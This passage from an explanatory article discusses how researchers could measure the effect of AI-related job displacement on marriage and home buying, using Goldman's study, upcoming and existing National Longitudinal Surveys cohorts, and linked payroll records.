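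Goldman found that college students are increasingly choosing subjects that lead to jobs with less AI exposure and stronger growth. Students may have other reasons for choosing these subjects, but changing degrees takes years and costs money, so their choices are stronger evidence of concern about AI than survey answers. However, the choices don't show when these students will marry or buy homes.

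### When a direct test will be possible

Researchers could eventually repeat Goldman's study for workers displaced by AI, using data from the next cohort of the National Longitudinal Surveys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to begin interviewing about 17,000 young people and their parents in the fall of 2027. That is almost twice as many as in the cohort that began in 1997, so the survey should include more people who lose a job early in their careers. According to KU News' *KU researcher part of national survey*, interviewers will follow participants for more than four decades and ask about jobs, income and assets.

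The results will take a long time. The participants will have been between 11 and 16 at the end of 2026, so the oldest will turn 25 in 2035. Someone who loses a job that year will not have ten years of follow-up until 2045. By then AI may have changed almost every occupation, so it could be hard to find a comparison group of unaffected workers.

The cohort born from 1980 through 1984 can provide earlier evidence. PolicyRisk's *Tracking Gen Y Careers?* (2025) lists a round of interviews scheduled for September 2025 to June 2026, which should capture some recent layoffs. Members of this cohort are now in their forties, and many have already married or bought a home. Their answers could show whether displacement from AI-exposed jobs leads to divorce or the loss of a home, but not whether it delays a first home purchase at 30.

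Americans who are 25 to 35 today were born between the two cohorts, so neither will include them, though the April results on homes and marriage matter most for this age group. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics covers them, but Quinby and Wettstein found its samples too small for their own study of job loss. Researchers could get an answer sooner by linking payroll records like ADP's to property and marriage records, much as the Scandinavian studies did with government registers. They would also need to know why each job ended.
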